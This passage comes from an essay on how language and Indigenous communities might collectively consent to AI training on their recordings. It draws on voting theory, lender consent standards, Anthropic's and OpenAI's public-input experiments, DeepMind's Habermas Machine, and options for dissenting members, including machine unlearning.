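The total is lowest at two thirds. With curves of this shape, the best share is a/(a + b), where a is the 40 in the first formula and b is the 20 in the second. If the licence allowed the company to clone voices and this raised a to 180, the best share would be 90%. A more realistic decision cost would rise faster near 100%, which would keep the best share further below 100%.

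A group should therefore have more than one decision rule. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want rules that require broad agreement for decisions that could take away their property or other rights. They mention zoning laws under which nearly all the neighbours may have to agree to a change to one plot. Similarly, a language organisation could choose a web host by simple majority but require much more support before it hands over recordings of members' voices. Sometimes no collective rule is worth having. If members in the example expected to lose only 10 units when each speaker licensed recordings separately, they would do better to let individuals decide.

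Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority, and write that 51% would not seem much better than 49%. But two opposed groups can both reach a threshold below half. If 49% were enough, one group could grant the licence in May and another could revoke it in June.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that decision costs are the only good reason to depart from unanimity. They keep unanimity only for choosing the basic rules. At that stage, people do not know whether they will be in the majority or the minority on later questions, so they have little reason to favour a rule that helps one side. Each person can weigh the expected losses from being outvoted against the bargaining they expect to avoid, and all of them may agree to let later decisions pass without unanimity.

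The 1,000 minority-dialect speakers in the earlier example, however, already know that the 9,000 others can outvote them whenever the two dialects' interests conflict. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society divided into predictable coalitions, one of which has a clear advantage. So their argument does not show that these speakers should accept plain majority rule, and it leaves room for safeguards such as a subgroup veto. Their argument does suggest a partial remedy. Decisions that treat everyone alike have lower external costs, so the organisation could require any licence to apply the same restrictions to every recording and divide the fee equally.

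### Two theorems about majority rule

The political scientist Douglas Rae, in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), asks the same question about how many must agree, but counts disappointments instead of costs. A member is disappointed when a motion they support fails or one they oppose passes. Michael Taylor proved Rae's conjecture that simple majority rule makes disappointment least likely for a typical member. The result assumes that nobody knows members' future preferences, that members vote independently, and that the two kinds of disappointment are equally bad.

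With five members who are each equally likely to vote either way, a typical member is disappointed 31% of the time if three votes are needed, 38% if four are needed and 47% if all five are. Majority rule gives the lowest figure because it disappoints the smaller side however the vote splits.

The assumption that losing a vote is equally bad for both sides is doubtful for AI training. A community that refuses a good licence can usually accept another later, but it may never recover recordings that a company has copied. Suppose an unwanted licence is c times as bad for an opponent as a missed one is for a supporter. Total harm is then smallest if the licence passes only when supporters outnumber opponents by more than c to 1, which is a vote share above c/(1 + c). If c is 2, the threshold is two thirds.

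The mathematician Kenneth May proved a second result in 1952, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives as an early example of a characterisation theorem, one that identifies the conditions only a single method satisfies. May showed that, when there are two options, majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

1. It gives a result, possibly a tie, for every pattern of votes.
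2. It treats voters alike, so the result is the same if two people swap ballots.
3. It treats the options alike, so the result reverses if every voter switches sides.
4. If the options are tied and one voter moves towards the licence, the licence wins.

Unanimity and two-thirds rules both fail the third condition, neutrality, because they make it easier to refuse a licence than to grant one. May recognised that the case for neutrality is not obvious. It makes sense in an election for chair, where neither candidate deserves an advantage, but a community that cannot take back its data has good reason to make refusal easier. May's theorem also does not extend to a choice among a research licence, a commercial licence and no licence, where majority preferences can form the kind of cycle described earlier.

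### What a veto protects

Unanimity becomes very unlikely as a group grows, even when nearly everyone agrees. If 500 people each independently have a 99% chance of approving a licence, the chance that all of them approve is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. For a 50% chance of unanimity, each person would need about a 99.86% chance of approving.

Real members talk to each other, so their votes are not independent and full agreement is more common than this calculation implies. Some of that agreement may come from pressure. Rousseau observed that unanimity appears in healthy assemblies and also among people too frightened to disagree. He repeats Tacitus's story of Roman senators who cursed the emperor's rival while making a loud din, so that the rival could not know what each of them had said if he ever came to power. A disability organisation that asks for consent in a WhatsApp group, where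 everyone can see who refuses, should not trust a unanimous reply too much.

Giving every member a veto favours whatever happens when the group fails to agree. Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station that turned down offers for its recordings, held the only copies. For a group in that position, the default is no training, so a single veto would protect every speaker who fears misuse but work against those who want a better speech tool.

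Novelists whose books are already in scraped datasets face the opposite default. If 500 of them want to negotiate common terms with a developer, but their association may act only if all agree, one objector can leave all 500 without terms while the developer keeps using their books. The law can create the same default. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive generally allows anyone to mine works they can lawfully access, including for commercial purposes, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. A unanimity rule, which protects dissenters in the Māori case, would therefore mainly protect the developer here. A community can allow for this by requiring a large majority to release material and a smaller one to restrict or reclaim it.

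### Consent despite explicit disagreement

Under paragraph 12 of Performance Standard 7, which the IFC applies to companies that borrow from it, free, prior and informed consent does not require unanimity. It "may be achieved even when individuals or groups within the community explicitly disagree". The company must negotiate in good faith and document the process both sides accepted and the evidence that they agreed.

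According to a footnote to paragraph 10 on what counts as a decision, companies should expect internal dissent and allow enough time for conclusions that are "considered legitimate by the majority of the concerned participants". This test differs from a majority vote for the project, because a villager can vote against a dam and still think the village decided properly. Even if a majority voted for the dam, the decision would fail the test if most participants considered the meeting rigged. A weakness of the test is that it counts only participants, which excludes people who never heard about the meeting.

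The IFC wrote the standard mainly with land in mind, but paragraph 17 also covers the commercial use of Indigenous peoples' cultural heritage, including their knowledge. A company planning such use must tell them their legal rights, the scope of the plan and its possible consequences, then obtain their consent and share the benefits fairly. A borrower that planned to sell a model trained on recorded oral histories would probably have to meet these requirements.

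Many commercial banks follow the Equator Principles, a related set of rules. The Equator Principles Association's *Evaluating Projects with Affected Indigenous Peoples* (2020), a voluntary guidance note, states that consent "does not confer veto rights on individuals or sub-groups". If a subgroup disagrees with the majority, the bank should assess the problem with its advisers and consider options such as mediation or changes to the project. The bank may still conclude that the community has consented.

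Making a decision binding without unanimity is defensible as long as the community as a whole can refuse. But the Equator Principles Association also allows for good-faith negotiation to end without agreement. The bank then decides at its "sole discretion" whether to lend, and need not tell the association if it does. In that case the community, like a dissenting subgroup, has no veto, and the majority's refusal may have as little effect as the subgroup's.

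Critics object that lenders wrote these rules for themselves and seldom recorded anyone's consent. Salcito (2020), in *FPIC at the IFC*, a report for the human rights organisation NomoGaia, examined the IFC's public records from 2012 to 2020. Of 2,116 projects in its portfolio, the IFC had applied Performance Standard 7 to only 29 where Indigenous peoples were known to be present. Nineteen of those met at least one condition that requires consent, but only four had a documented negotiation with all the relevant groups.

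The comparison with 2,116 projects makes the record look worse than it is, since many of those projects were nowhere near Indigenous land. *"Missing Peoples" at IFC* (Salcito, 2021) provides a fairer comparison group of 502 higher-risk projects in rural or undeveloped areas where public records did not rule out the presence of Indigenous peoples. The IFC also told Salcito that it holds consent documents it will not publish, so some communities may have agreed without a public record. Even so, four out of 19 is a poor result, and outsiders cannot check consent recorded only in unpublished documents.

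Documents can also mislead. In Kenya, an oil company reported an agreement with the Turkana people. Salcito describes how the charity Oxfam looked for a copy and learned that the communities had received two. One holder was away and the other could not find his. Residents did not know what was in the agreement, and within four months of its signing Turkana people had blocked the road and halted operations.

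In other projects, companies avoided seeking the group's consent by dealing with its members one at a time. A Vietnamese agricultural project compensated and resettled 21 Indigenous households individually. Some Indian projects treated families' individual land titles as a reason not to seek collective consent. A developer could do the same to a language community by buying recordings from individual speakers until it had enough to train a model.

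In most of these cases, companies and lenders decided that they did not need the group's consent, or that they already had it. They did not overrule a minority after a fair vote, so the cases are little evidence against the principle that a community can consent despite dissent. But the cases are a strong reason for someone other than the buyer to judge whether a community has agreed.

### Accepting a decision while opposing it

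Rousseau thought outvoted citizens should conclude they were wrong. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim described their position differently in a 1962 essay. He imagined a machine that takes citizens' choices between policies and selects one policy by a democratic rule. A citizen thinks policy A ought to be enacted and votes for it, but the machine selects B. As a democrat, the citizen now also thinks B ought to be enacted, and so seems to believe that two incompatible policies should both go ahead.

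Wollheim rejected two easy solutions to this paradox. One is that the citizen wanted A only if the majority wanted it too. But if everybody's preference took that form, the machine would have nothing to count. The other is that the citizen accepts B only out of prudence. That may be true of some people, but others believe they have a moral reason to respect the vote.

Wollheim's solution is that the two judgements have different grounds. A direct judgement concerns the policy itself, and an oblique one concerns what ought to happen given the result of a procedure. Suppose a speaker thinks it is wrong to license a company to synthesise the voices of dead elders, but the organisation votes to do so. The speaker can consistently believe that the licence is a mistake and that the organisation should honour it. They can keep arguing to revoke it, but they should not secretly delete the archive.

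Many people treat elections they have lost this way. The account shows that this attitude is consistent, though not that anyone must adopt it. Wollheim also required the two underlying principles to be compatible. Someone who believes that no vote could permit outsiders to hear a sacred song does not face his paradox, because that person denies that the organisation has authority over the song.

### People who never agreed

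The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that majority rule is incompatible with individual autonomy. He held that people have a duty to decide for themselves what to do, but authority is a right to be obeyed whatever they decide, so the two conflict. In his view, only a unanimous direct democracy avoids this conflict, because everyone obeys laws they have personally approved. A promise to accept majority decisions may be binding, but he thought people who make it give up their autonomy.

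One reply is that requiring unanimity limits autonomy too. If 499 speakers want a transcription tool and one refuses, the 499 have to live with that person's choice. A licence vote also demands much less of people than a state does, because objectors must not obstruct the licence but usually don't have to do anything.

A. John Simmons makes a more limited objection in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Simmons accepts that people can bind themselves by consenting, but thinks few citizens ever have. Silence counts as consent only when people know someone is asking for it, have a reasonable way to refuse, and would not suffer badly for refusing. Continuing to live somewhere does not meet these conditions, because most people who stay are not choosing between consent and refusal. Receiving a benefit is not enough either, unless they willingly accepted it.

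Most speakers of a language seem never to have agreed to let an organisation vote on their behalf, and an email announcing that silence means consent would not change that. A majority therefore cannot oblige an unwilling speaker to record new sentences for the company.

But a collective decision can be binding without creating a personal duty of that kind. It can settle what the organisation does with an archive it legitimately controls, and determine whether the company has a licence. When shareholders vote to sell a building, those who voted against the sale need not approve of it, but the company still sells the building. It is harder to determine how much of a community archive the organisation controls, since a recording also belongs in some sense to the person speaking.

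Individuals keep some rights whatever the group decides. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a recording of an identifiable living person is personal data. A developer who relies on consent to use it must get that consent from the person, or from a young child's parent, and the person can withdraw it at any time. The regulation gives developers other legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the individual's, but a community's vote is not one of them. These rights end at death unless a member state provides otherwise, so the regulation may no longer protect many of the best speakers in an old language archive.

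### Permission from the group and from the individual

One answer is to require two permissions. The community decides whether the archive may go to a developer, and each recorded person then decides about their own recordings. Medical research offers a partial precedent. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, researchers may need to consult community leaders, but they may not enrol anyone capable of consenting who has not personally agreed. The CARE principles also recognise both kinds of consent.

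Each permission prevents something the other does not. The group's permission prevents a company from assembling an archive through private deals, the way some companies acquired land in the IFC's projects. The individual's permission prevents a majority from giving away the voice of someone who objects. Unlike a personal opt-out, it also keeps anyone who has never replied out of the dataset.

The drawback is that less material becomes available. In the earlier example, 180 of the 300 recorded speakers favoured the licence. If the community approved it and the other 120 withheld their recordings, the company would receive recordings from 60% of the recorded speakers. The people who refused might be mostly elders or speakers of the minority dialect, in which case the model would work worst for them. If every speaker in the community had a ballot, the community would refuse the licence by 5,100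 votes to 4,900, and the 180 who favoured it could not release their part of the archive.

Requiring individual permission also requires unanimity among the people in each recording. If four people take part in a recorded conversation and each would independently agree with probability 0.6, all four agree only about 13% of the time. The organisation could cut out the voices of those who refuse, but that would break up the conversations, and a language archive without conversations is a poor guide to how people talk. The organisation would also have to trace everyone recorded, some of whom may have moved away or died, and decide whether a family can give permission for a dead relative.

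Even requiring permission from both the community and each recorded speaker protects objectors only in part. A model trained on 180 willing speakers can still transcribe the speech of the 120 who refused, and the thousands who were never recorded have only their vote in the community's decision. Neither permission helps if the developer already has a copy of the recordings and the law does not require it to ask.

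## Procedures for reaching a decision in a divided community

A community that does not require unanimity still has to choose a procedure, and the same opinions can lead to different decisions under different procedures. Some of the evidence concerns AI training directly, because Anthropic and OpenAI have used public input to write or revise rules for their models. The rest is either hypothetical, such as the consent assembly, which nobody has yet held, or applies by analogy, such as Google DeepMind's test of its AI mediator on British political questions.

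### Consent assemblies

A mini-public is a randomly selected, demographically balanced panel that studies and debates a question for a wider population. Ireland has used mini-publics to consider same-sex marriage and abortion. Kyi and colleagues propose similar panels, which they call consent assemblies, to decide whether companies may process a population's data.

A regulator or a company would start the process with a written request describing the planned use of the data, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A neutral body, such as a national data protection authority, would then organise the assembly. Organisers of existing mini-publics invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and select 30 to 200 members from those who volunteer, so that the panel matches the population in age, gender and other characteristics. Kyi and colleagues would also include people with different attitudes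 to privacy in a consent assembly.

Members would first learn about the proposal from the company, regulators, lawyers and independent experts, which takes from a day to a few months in existing mini-publics. They would then debate it with a neutral facilitator and, ideally, negotiate terms with the company. Each assembly would consider a purpose, such as training image generators, rather than a single company's request, to keep the number of assemblies manageable.

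The assembly could accept the proposal, accept it with conditions or refuse it. After a refusal, the company would have to revise its proposal before another assembly considered it. A new panel would also meet when the technology or the law changed. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support, as many existing assemblies do. Regulators and companies that departed from a recommendation would have to explain why.

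Kyi and colleagues use speculative design, a method in which researchers imagine an institution in detail to see what it would require. In one of their two invented cases, a start-up offers to pay online platforms for their users' images to train a generative model. An assembly of users and non-users refuses because the people who uploaded the images could not have foreseen this use. The researchers wrote this outcome themselves, so it is not evidence of how a real assembly would vote.

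Evidence suggests that real mini-publics tend to agree. In a study of European citizens' assemblies by Jonas Lage and colleagues, 75% of the proposed policies had more than 90% agreement, and 90% of them had more than 70%. But the members of a mini-public usually help to write its proposals, and can change or drop the ones that meet resistance. A community that receives a finished licence from a company's lawyers has less room to do this. The figures are therefore better evidence for letting an assembly negotiate a licence than for asking it to vote yes or no.

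The 75% threshold can also leave a community without a decision. If 60 of 100 members want to accept a licence and 40 want to refuse it, neither recommendation has enough support. The outcome then depends on who already holds the data, as it does under a unanimity rule.

Luck can also decide the outcome when support is close to the threshold. Suppose 72% of a population favours a licence and nobody changes their mind during the debate. A random panel of 100 would still have about a 29% chance of including at least 75 supporters, enough to approve it. If the company could try two panels, it would have about a 50% chance of winning approval from at least one. A community that adopts this procedure should therefore decide in advance how much a company must change a rejected proposal before asking again.

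An assembly's approval can also mislead people outside it. After several weekends of study, 100 members may reach a view that the rest of the community does not share. That view may well be better informed, and producing such views is an assembly's main purpose. But it is an estimate of what the community would think if everyone had studied the licence, not of what most people in it think now.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

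The 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project is the best-documented case of members of the public writing rules for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. It could not balance the sample by race because its tools did not track race. After a pilot produced poor data, the researchers also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

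Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements from other participants. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add their own statements after voting on 30. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

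Moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because a training principle cannot give a model the means to report anything. This is reasonable if the task is to write training principles, but it limits what participants can demand. If a company asked a language community for principles, some speakers might reply that the company should pay them first or not build the model at all. A moderator would have the same reason to remove those replies, since a training principle cannot bring about either outcome.

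Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. The software records an agreement as 1, a pass as 0 and a disagreement as −1, and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). It then places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who voted alike close together, and groups them into two to five clusters.

Clustering in the Anthropic experiment produced two groups, of 708 and 386 people. These add up to 1,094, which is more than the stated sample. Participants cast fewer than one in seven of the possible votes on the 275 statements, so most of the data behind the map consisted of averages filled in for missing votes. The boundary between the groups was therefore probably less certain than two neat outlines on a map would suggest. The groups were based only on votes, so people of the same age, ethnicity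 or dialect may be in different groups.

### Group-aware consensus

Polis uses these groups to calculate group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. Let A<sub>g</sub> be the number of people in group g who agree with the statement, and N<sub>g</sub> the number in that group who vote on it, including those who pass. Small and colleagues estimate the group's agreement rate as

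P<sub>g</sub> = (1 + A<sub>g</sub>) / (2 + N<sub>g</sub>)

and multiply the rates of all k groups:

score = P<sub>1</sub> × P<sub>2</sub> × … × P<sub>k</sub>

The added 1 and 2 smooth the rate so that a few votes don't count too much. A group with no votes has a rate of 1/2, and a group in which all three voters agree has a rate of 4/5 instead of 1. With thousands of voters, the smoothing makes almost no difference. Because the score is a product, a single group that rejects a statement can bring it close to zero even if all the other groups support the statement.

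The language community discussed earlier shows the effect. Suppose the company responds to objections to its original licence by offering a narrower one that bans voice cloning and requires the company to test the model on the minority dialect.

| Group | Support for original licence | Support for narrower licence |
|---|---|---|
| Main-dialect villagers | 40% | 70% |
| City speakers | 70% | 75% |
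| Minority-dialect villagers | 10% | 60% |
| Descendants | 80% | 75% |
| Everyone | 56% | 72% |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.02 | 0.24 |

If descendants can vote, both licences pass under majority rule and fail under a 75% threshold, the narrower licence by 400 votes. Their consensus scores differ clearly, at about 0.02 (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.80) for one and about 0.24 (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.75) for the other.

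The score shows which licence has broader support, but someone still has to choose the cut-off for accepting it, and a cut-off from one exercise may not suit another. The Anthropic experiment used a cut-off of 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches it if about 85% of each group agrees. With four groups, about 92% of each would have to agree.

Drawing the groups differently also changes the score, even if nobody changes their mind. If the organisation counted all the villagers as one group, the narrower licence's score would rise from 0.24 to 0.38. If it also merged the city speakers with the descendants, the score would be 0.51. Letting Polis find the groups avoids deliberate manipulation, but the software may put speakers of the minority dialect in the same cluster as their neighbours if they vote alike on most statements and differ only about the licence.

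Group-aware consensus also gives each group equal weight, regardless of size. Winning over another 100 minority-dialect speakers would double the original licence's score, while winning over another 100 main-dialect villagers would raise it by only 5%. This gives small groups a lot of influence, as intended. A community-wide percentage threshold gives them much less. A licence supported by no minority-dialect speakers but 82% of everyone else would have almost 76% support overall and pass a 75% threshold, but its consensus score would be below 0.001.

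Requiring a majority in each group would be simpler and have a similar effect. The narrower licence would pass, the original would fail, and members could check the result without multiplying anything. Someone would still have to define the groups, preferably before the company makes an offer.

### From statements to a trained model

To build the public constitution, the researchers ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match Anthropic's existing constitution, because they had not changed their training method and thought it more likely to work on a document of similar length. The length of the existing constitution therefore limited how much the public could contribute. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723, and more than half the statements fell below it, since the median was 0.70.

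Three researchers merged similar statements, so that an idea would not count for more just because many people had submitted it. They then reworded the statements as instructions the training method could use. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Every statement in the constitution needed the agreement of at least 72% of each opinion group, so the larger group could not impose a principle on the smaller one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe this process as a kind of majority rule. But the process did not protect people who were too few or too scattered to form a group. A sample of 1,002 Americans would probably not include anyone with dwarfism, for example. Such people had to rely on the goodwill of others, which did exist here, since one principle is that responses should be accessible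 and adaptable to people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language, and the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 72.4%. On school mathematics, the public model scored 85.6% and the other model 85.2%. The reduction in bias mentioned earlier was comparatively large for disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. They rated the model trained on Anthropic's constitution as more harmless, but the difference was only just significant.

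On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to Americans' opinions than the other model's were, for groups across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public constitution stressed impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. People may not want an assistant to share their politics, so a model's resemblance to a community is a poor measure of how well it follows the community's instructions.

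The experiment did not directly measure whether the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. A community that adds a clause to a constitution would therefore need a separate test to know whether the clause had any effect.

### OpenAI's public input in 2025

OpenAI has since run exercises of about the same size. When it released an updated Model Spec in February 2025, it mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In a study it published that August, participants ranked four answers to each of several prompts that OpenAI had selected, without having read the Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

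This makes the figure harder to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might read the Model Spec differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model it used. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The average also hides disagreements, which were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

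OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed amendments. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes and tested whether they increased agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference that the first method missed.

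The higher a rule ranked in the Model Spec, the less likely OpenAI was to adopt a change to it. The company also worked only with preferences shared across the whole group of participants, so a question that split them in half would leave the existing rule in place. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone on such questions, and suggests that later work could define several defaults. It published the data, so outsiders can look for divisions among the participants. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something OpenAI is still investing in.

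### The discursive dilemma

Participants in the OpenAI study judged each difference in behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another. Huang and colleagues also selected principles one at a time and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Collecting judgements this way can produce decisions that contradict each other, even if every participant is consistent.

Suppose the three members of a language council agree that they should grant a licence if and only if the community can enforce the terms and the model works for both dialects.

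| Member | Can we enforce the terms? | Will it work for both dialects? | Grant the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority thinks each condition for granting the licence holds, yet a majority also wants to refuse it. Christian List and Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma and proved in 2002 that it extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it lets members hold any consistent views, treats members equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only members' answers to that question.

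The council can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conditions or only on the licence. If it votes on the conditions, it grants a licence that two of its three members oppose. If it votes on the licence, it refuses it but cannot give the company a reason that most members accept. Voting on the conditions makes the decision easier to explain and to challenge, which may matter more to a council that has to answer to thousands of speakers. The council should choose which vote to hold before members reveal their views, so that a chair who knows those views cannot pick the vote that gives the outcome the chair wants.

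A higher threshold can prevent an assembly from accepting both conditions for a licence but rejecting the licence itself, though it may leave the assembly without a decision. In an assembly of 100 with a 75% threshold, if 75 members accept each of two conditions, at least 50 accept both. There cannot then be 75 votes against the licence, but there may be only 50 for it, which is also below the threshold.

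The contradiction can return with three conditions. Suppose 25 members doubt only the first condition, 25 doubt only the second, 25 doubt only the third, and 25 accept all three. Each condition gets 75 votes, but the 75 members who doubt one of them want to refuse the licence. This is a practical problem for consent assemblies, which may consent with conditions and could easily vote on those one by one. A final vote on the whole package would at least reveal the contradiction.

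Most people could support two principles in a constitution and still dislike how a model chooses between them. For example, the statements that Huang and colleagues supplied at the start included one against censoring even potentially offensive content and another against racist or sexist remarks. A model has to choose between these when a user asks for a racist joke.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis maps disagreement. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that the Habermas Machine instead reduces a group's opinions to a single consensus statement. Google DeepMind researchers built this AI mediator and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that they tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, using questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

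Each person in a group of about five privately writes a short opinion, and the members do not talk to each other at any point in the procedure. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the leading drafts. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system then produces revised drafts for another vote.

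In 75 of the groups, one participant acted as a human mediator and wrote a competing statement. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest win over mediators who had some training and were promised a bonus but were not professionals. Groups became less divided in the main experiments, which had no human mediator. In the first of these, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not become less divided.

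The researchers also measured how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions, using software that places a text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The first statements gave minority opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. Despite this extra weight, people moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

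That is not necessarily unfair, since the majority may have had better arguments. But the measure shows only how far a statement leans to each side, not whether it keeps the minority's reasons. One villager might oppose a licence because the model will misspell her dialect, and another because it will use her late father's voice. A statement could move towards "disagree" without mentioning either reason. Outside readers judged whether the statements included the minority view, and found no significant difference between the machine's and the human mediators'.

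### Criticism of the machine

Some later critics question the machine's aim. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it overrates agreement, confines participation to private writing, and leaves people little to do but supply opinions and rate them. A language model generated the candidate questions, though the researchers vetted them. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the kind of agreement such a machine produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, so a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the theory it is named after. A Communications of the ACM blog post accepts the study's statistics but criticises its idea of deliberation as too simple.

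The 2024 paper anticipates part of this criticism. A group statement can describe several opposing views, and people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. The researchers also wanted any real use of the machine to be part of a larger process with carefully selected participants. This is a good defence of the machine as a drafting tool, but it is less convincing if an organisation publishes the statement alone, because readers cannot tell whether people endorsed it as their own opinion or as a fair summary of everyone's.

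In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, several of the machine's developers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) warn that the system may misread people who write in non-standard English or another language. They also note that nothing in the original design ensured that the drafts covered a range of views. With large groups, the system might produce bland statements, and it is already hard to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes opinions that nobody expressed. People who never meet also miss the chance to build trust, which they may need to carry out the decision together.

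Misreading is the most serious of these risks for a small language community. Members vote on the leading drafts, but if the system wrongly predicts the views of minority-dialect speakers, it may discard the drafts they would have preferred before anyone sees them. The developers suggest letting people see and correct the system's predictions. They also suggest dividing large groups into virtual tables of ten and combining the results in stages, so members can inspect the statement at each stage. A community that tried this should keep the intermediate statements, because an objection confined to a few tables could disappear when the system combines the results.

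### Calling the result "what the community wants"

Members supported the narrower licence by 72% to 28%, so the company would have some basis for announcing that the community wants it. But that announcement would leave out the 40% of minority-dialect speakers who did not support the licence, and the people who voted yes only because the original licence was worse. A yes-or-no vote does not distinguish these reluctant supporters from enthusiasts.

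Publishing the consensus score instead would not help much. A score of 0.24 could mean that 70% of each of four groups supports the licence, or that three groups support it unanimously and only 24% of the fourth does. Every group is mildly divided in the first case, whereas in the second case one group mostly rejects what everyone else wants. A mediator's statement might obscure the same difference with a phrase such as "we support the licence provided that it respects all speakers".

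The organisation could avoid most of this by publishing the level of support in each group, the exact question, who wrote it, and which proposals it removed before the vote. It could also let those who voted no explain their reasons in their own words. Publishing results for very small groups might reveal how individuals voted, so the organisation may sometimes have to combine groups and say so. The company could then accurately announce that a majority of every group supports the narrower licence.

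## What dissenting members can do

If the language organisation signs the narrower licence, the company will build a model of the language even though 3,650 of the organisation's 13,000 voters opposed the licence.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members disappointed by an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them argue for longer before they leave. Hirschman noticed that easy exit can weaken voice. For example, Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers who would have complained loudest sent their goods by lorry instead.

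### Objecting, publishing a dissent and appealing

Objecting before the vote is the least demanding way to voice dissent and can have the largest effect on the model. A villager who explains that the archive contains a recording of her late father's voice may persuade the organisation to remove it before the company receives anything. She has to spend some time on this and, in a small place, disagree openly with her neighbours.

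After the vote, the losing side can publish a minority report explaining its reasons alongside the decision. The report doesn't change the training data, but it can influence how people test the model. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a public record that links each complaint to a repeatable test. For example, if the dissenters predicted that the model would misrecognise speech in the minority dialect, the organisation could run the same 200 dialect sentences on every new version. If the results got worse, a community steward could ask for a pause in the service. The pause would work only if the body using the model had agreed to it. Mushkani has not yet tested the design in a working service.

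In an appeal, a dissenter asks someone else to set the decision aside. This takes more work, because the dissenter usually has to show that the organisation broke a rule, perhaps with a lawyer's help. It also requires a reviewer other than the board that signed, which Julia Martinez did not have at Santa Clara. Even a successful appeal may leave the model unchanged if the company trained it while the case was pending. The organisation should therefore hold back the recordings until the deadline for appeals has passed.

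### Opting out and leaving

An opt-out lets a member stay out of an arrangement the community has accepted. Members who say nothing are included, so a dissenter has to hear about the licence, work out which recordings are theirs and opt out before a deadline. They probably also give up a share of the fee. In return, the model is not trained on their voice, though it may still transcribe them.

Members who leave the organisation give up more than those who dissent from within, and often achieve less. A speaker who resigns loses the right to vote on the next licence, and the company can keep using their recordings unless the contract prohibits it.

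Members who resign also cannot withdraw data that describes the members collectively. A dictionary or a set of typical pronunciations still describes a speaker who has left, and a model built on it will still affect that speaker. Hirschman discussed a similar case, in which parents move their child to a private school but still live among people educated in public schools, so they still have a reason to care about those schools. For the same reason, a member who dislikes a speech model may do better to stay and argue.

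### Removing data from a trained model

Data is easy to withhold before training but hard to remove afterwards. Each example slightly changes many parameters, and later examples change the same parameters again, so the model has no separate record of one speaker's data that an engineer could delete.

The only certain method is to train again without the data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this takes by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. If there are 20 equal parts and each speaker's recordings are in one randomly chosen part, one speaker's withdrawal means retraining only one of the 20 models. But if the 120 recorded speakers who opposed the original licence all withdrew, all 20 would probably need retraining. Models trained on small parts also tend to perform worse.

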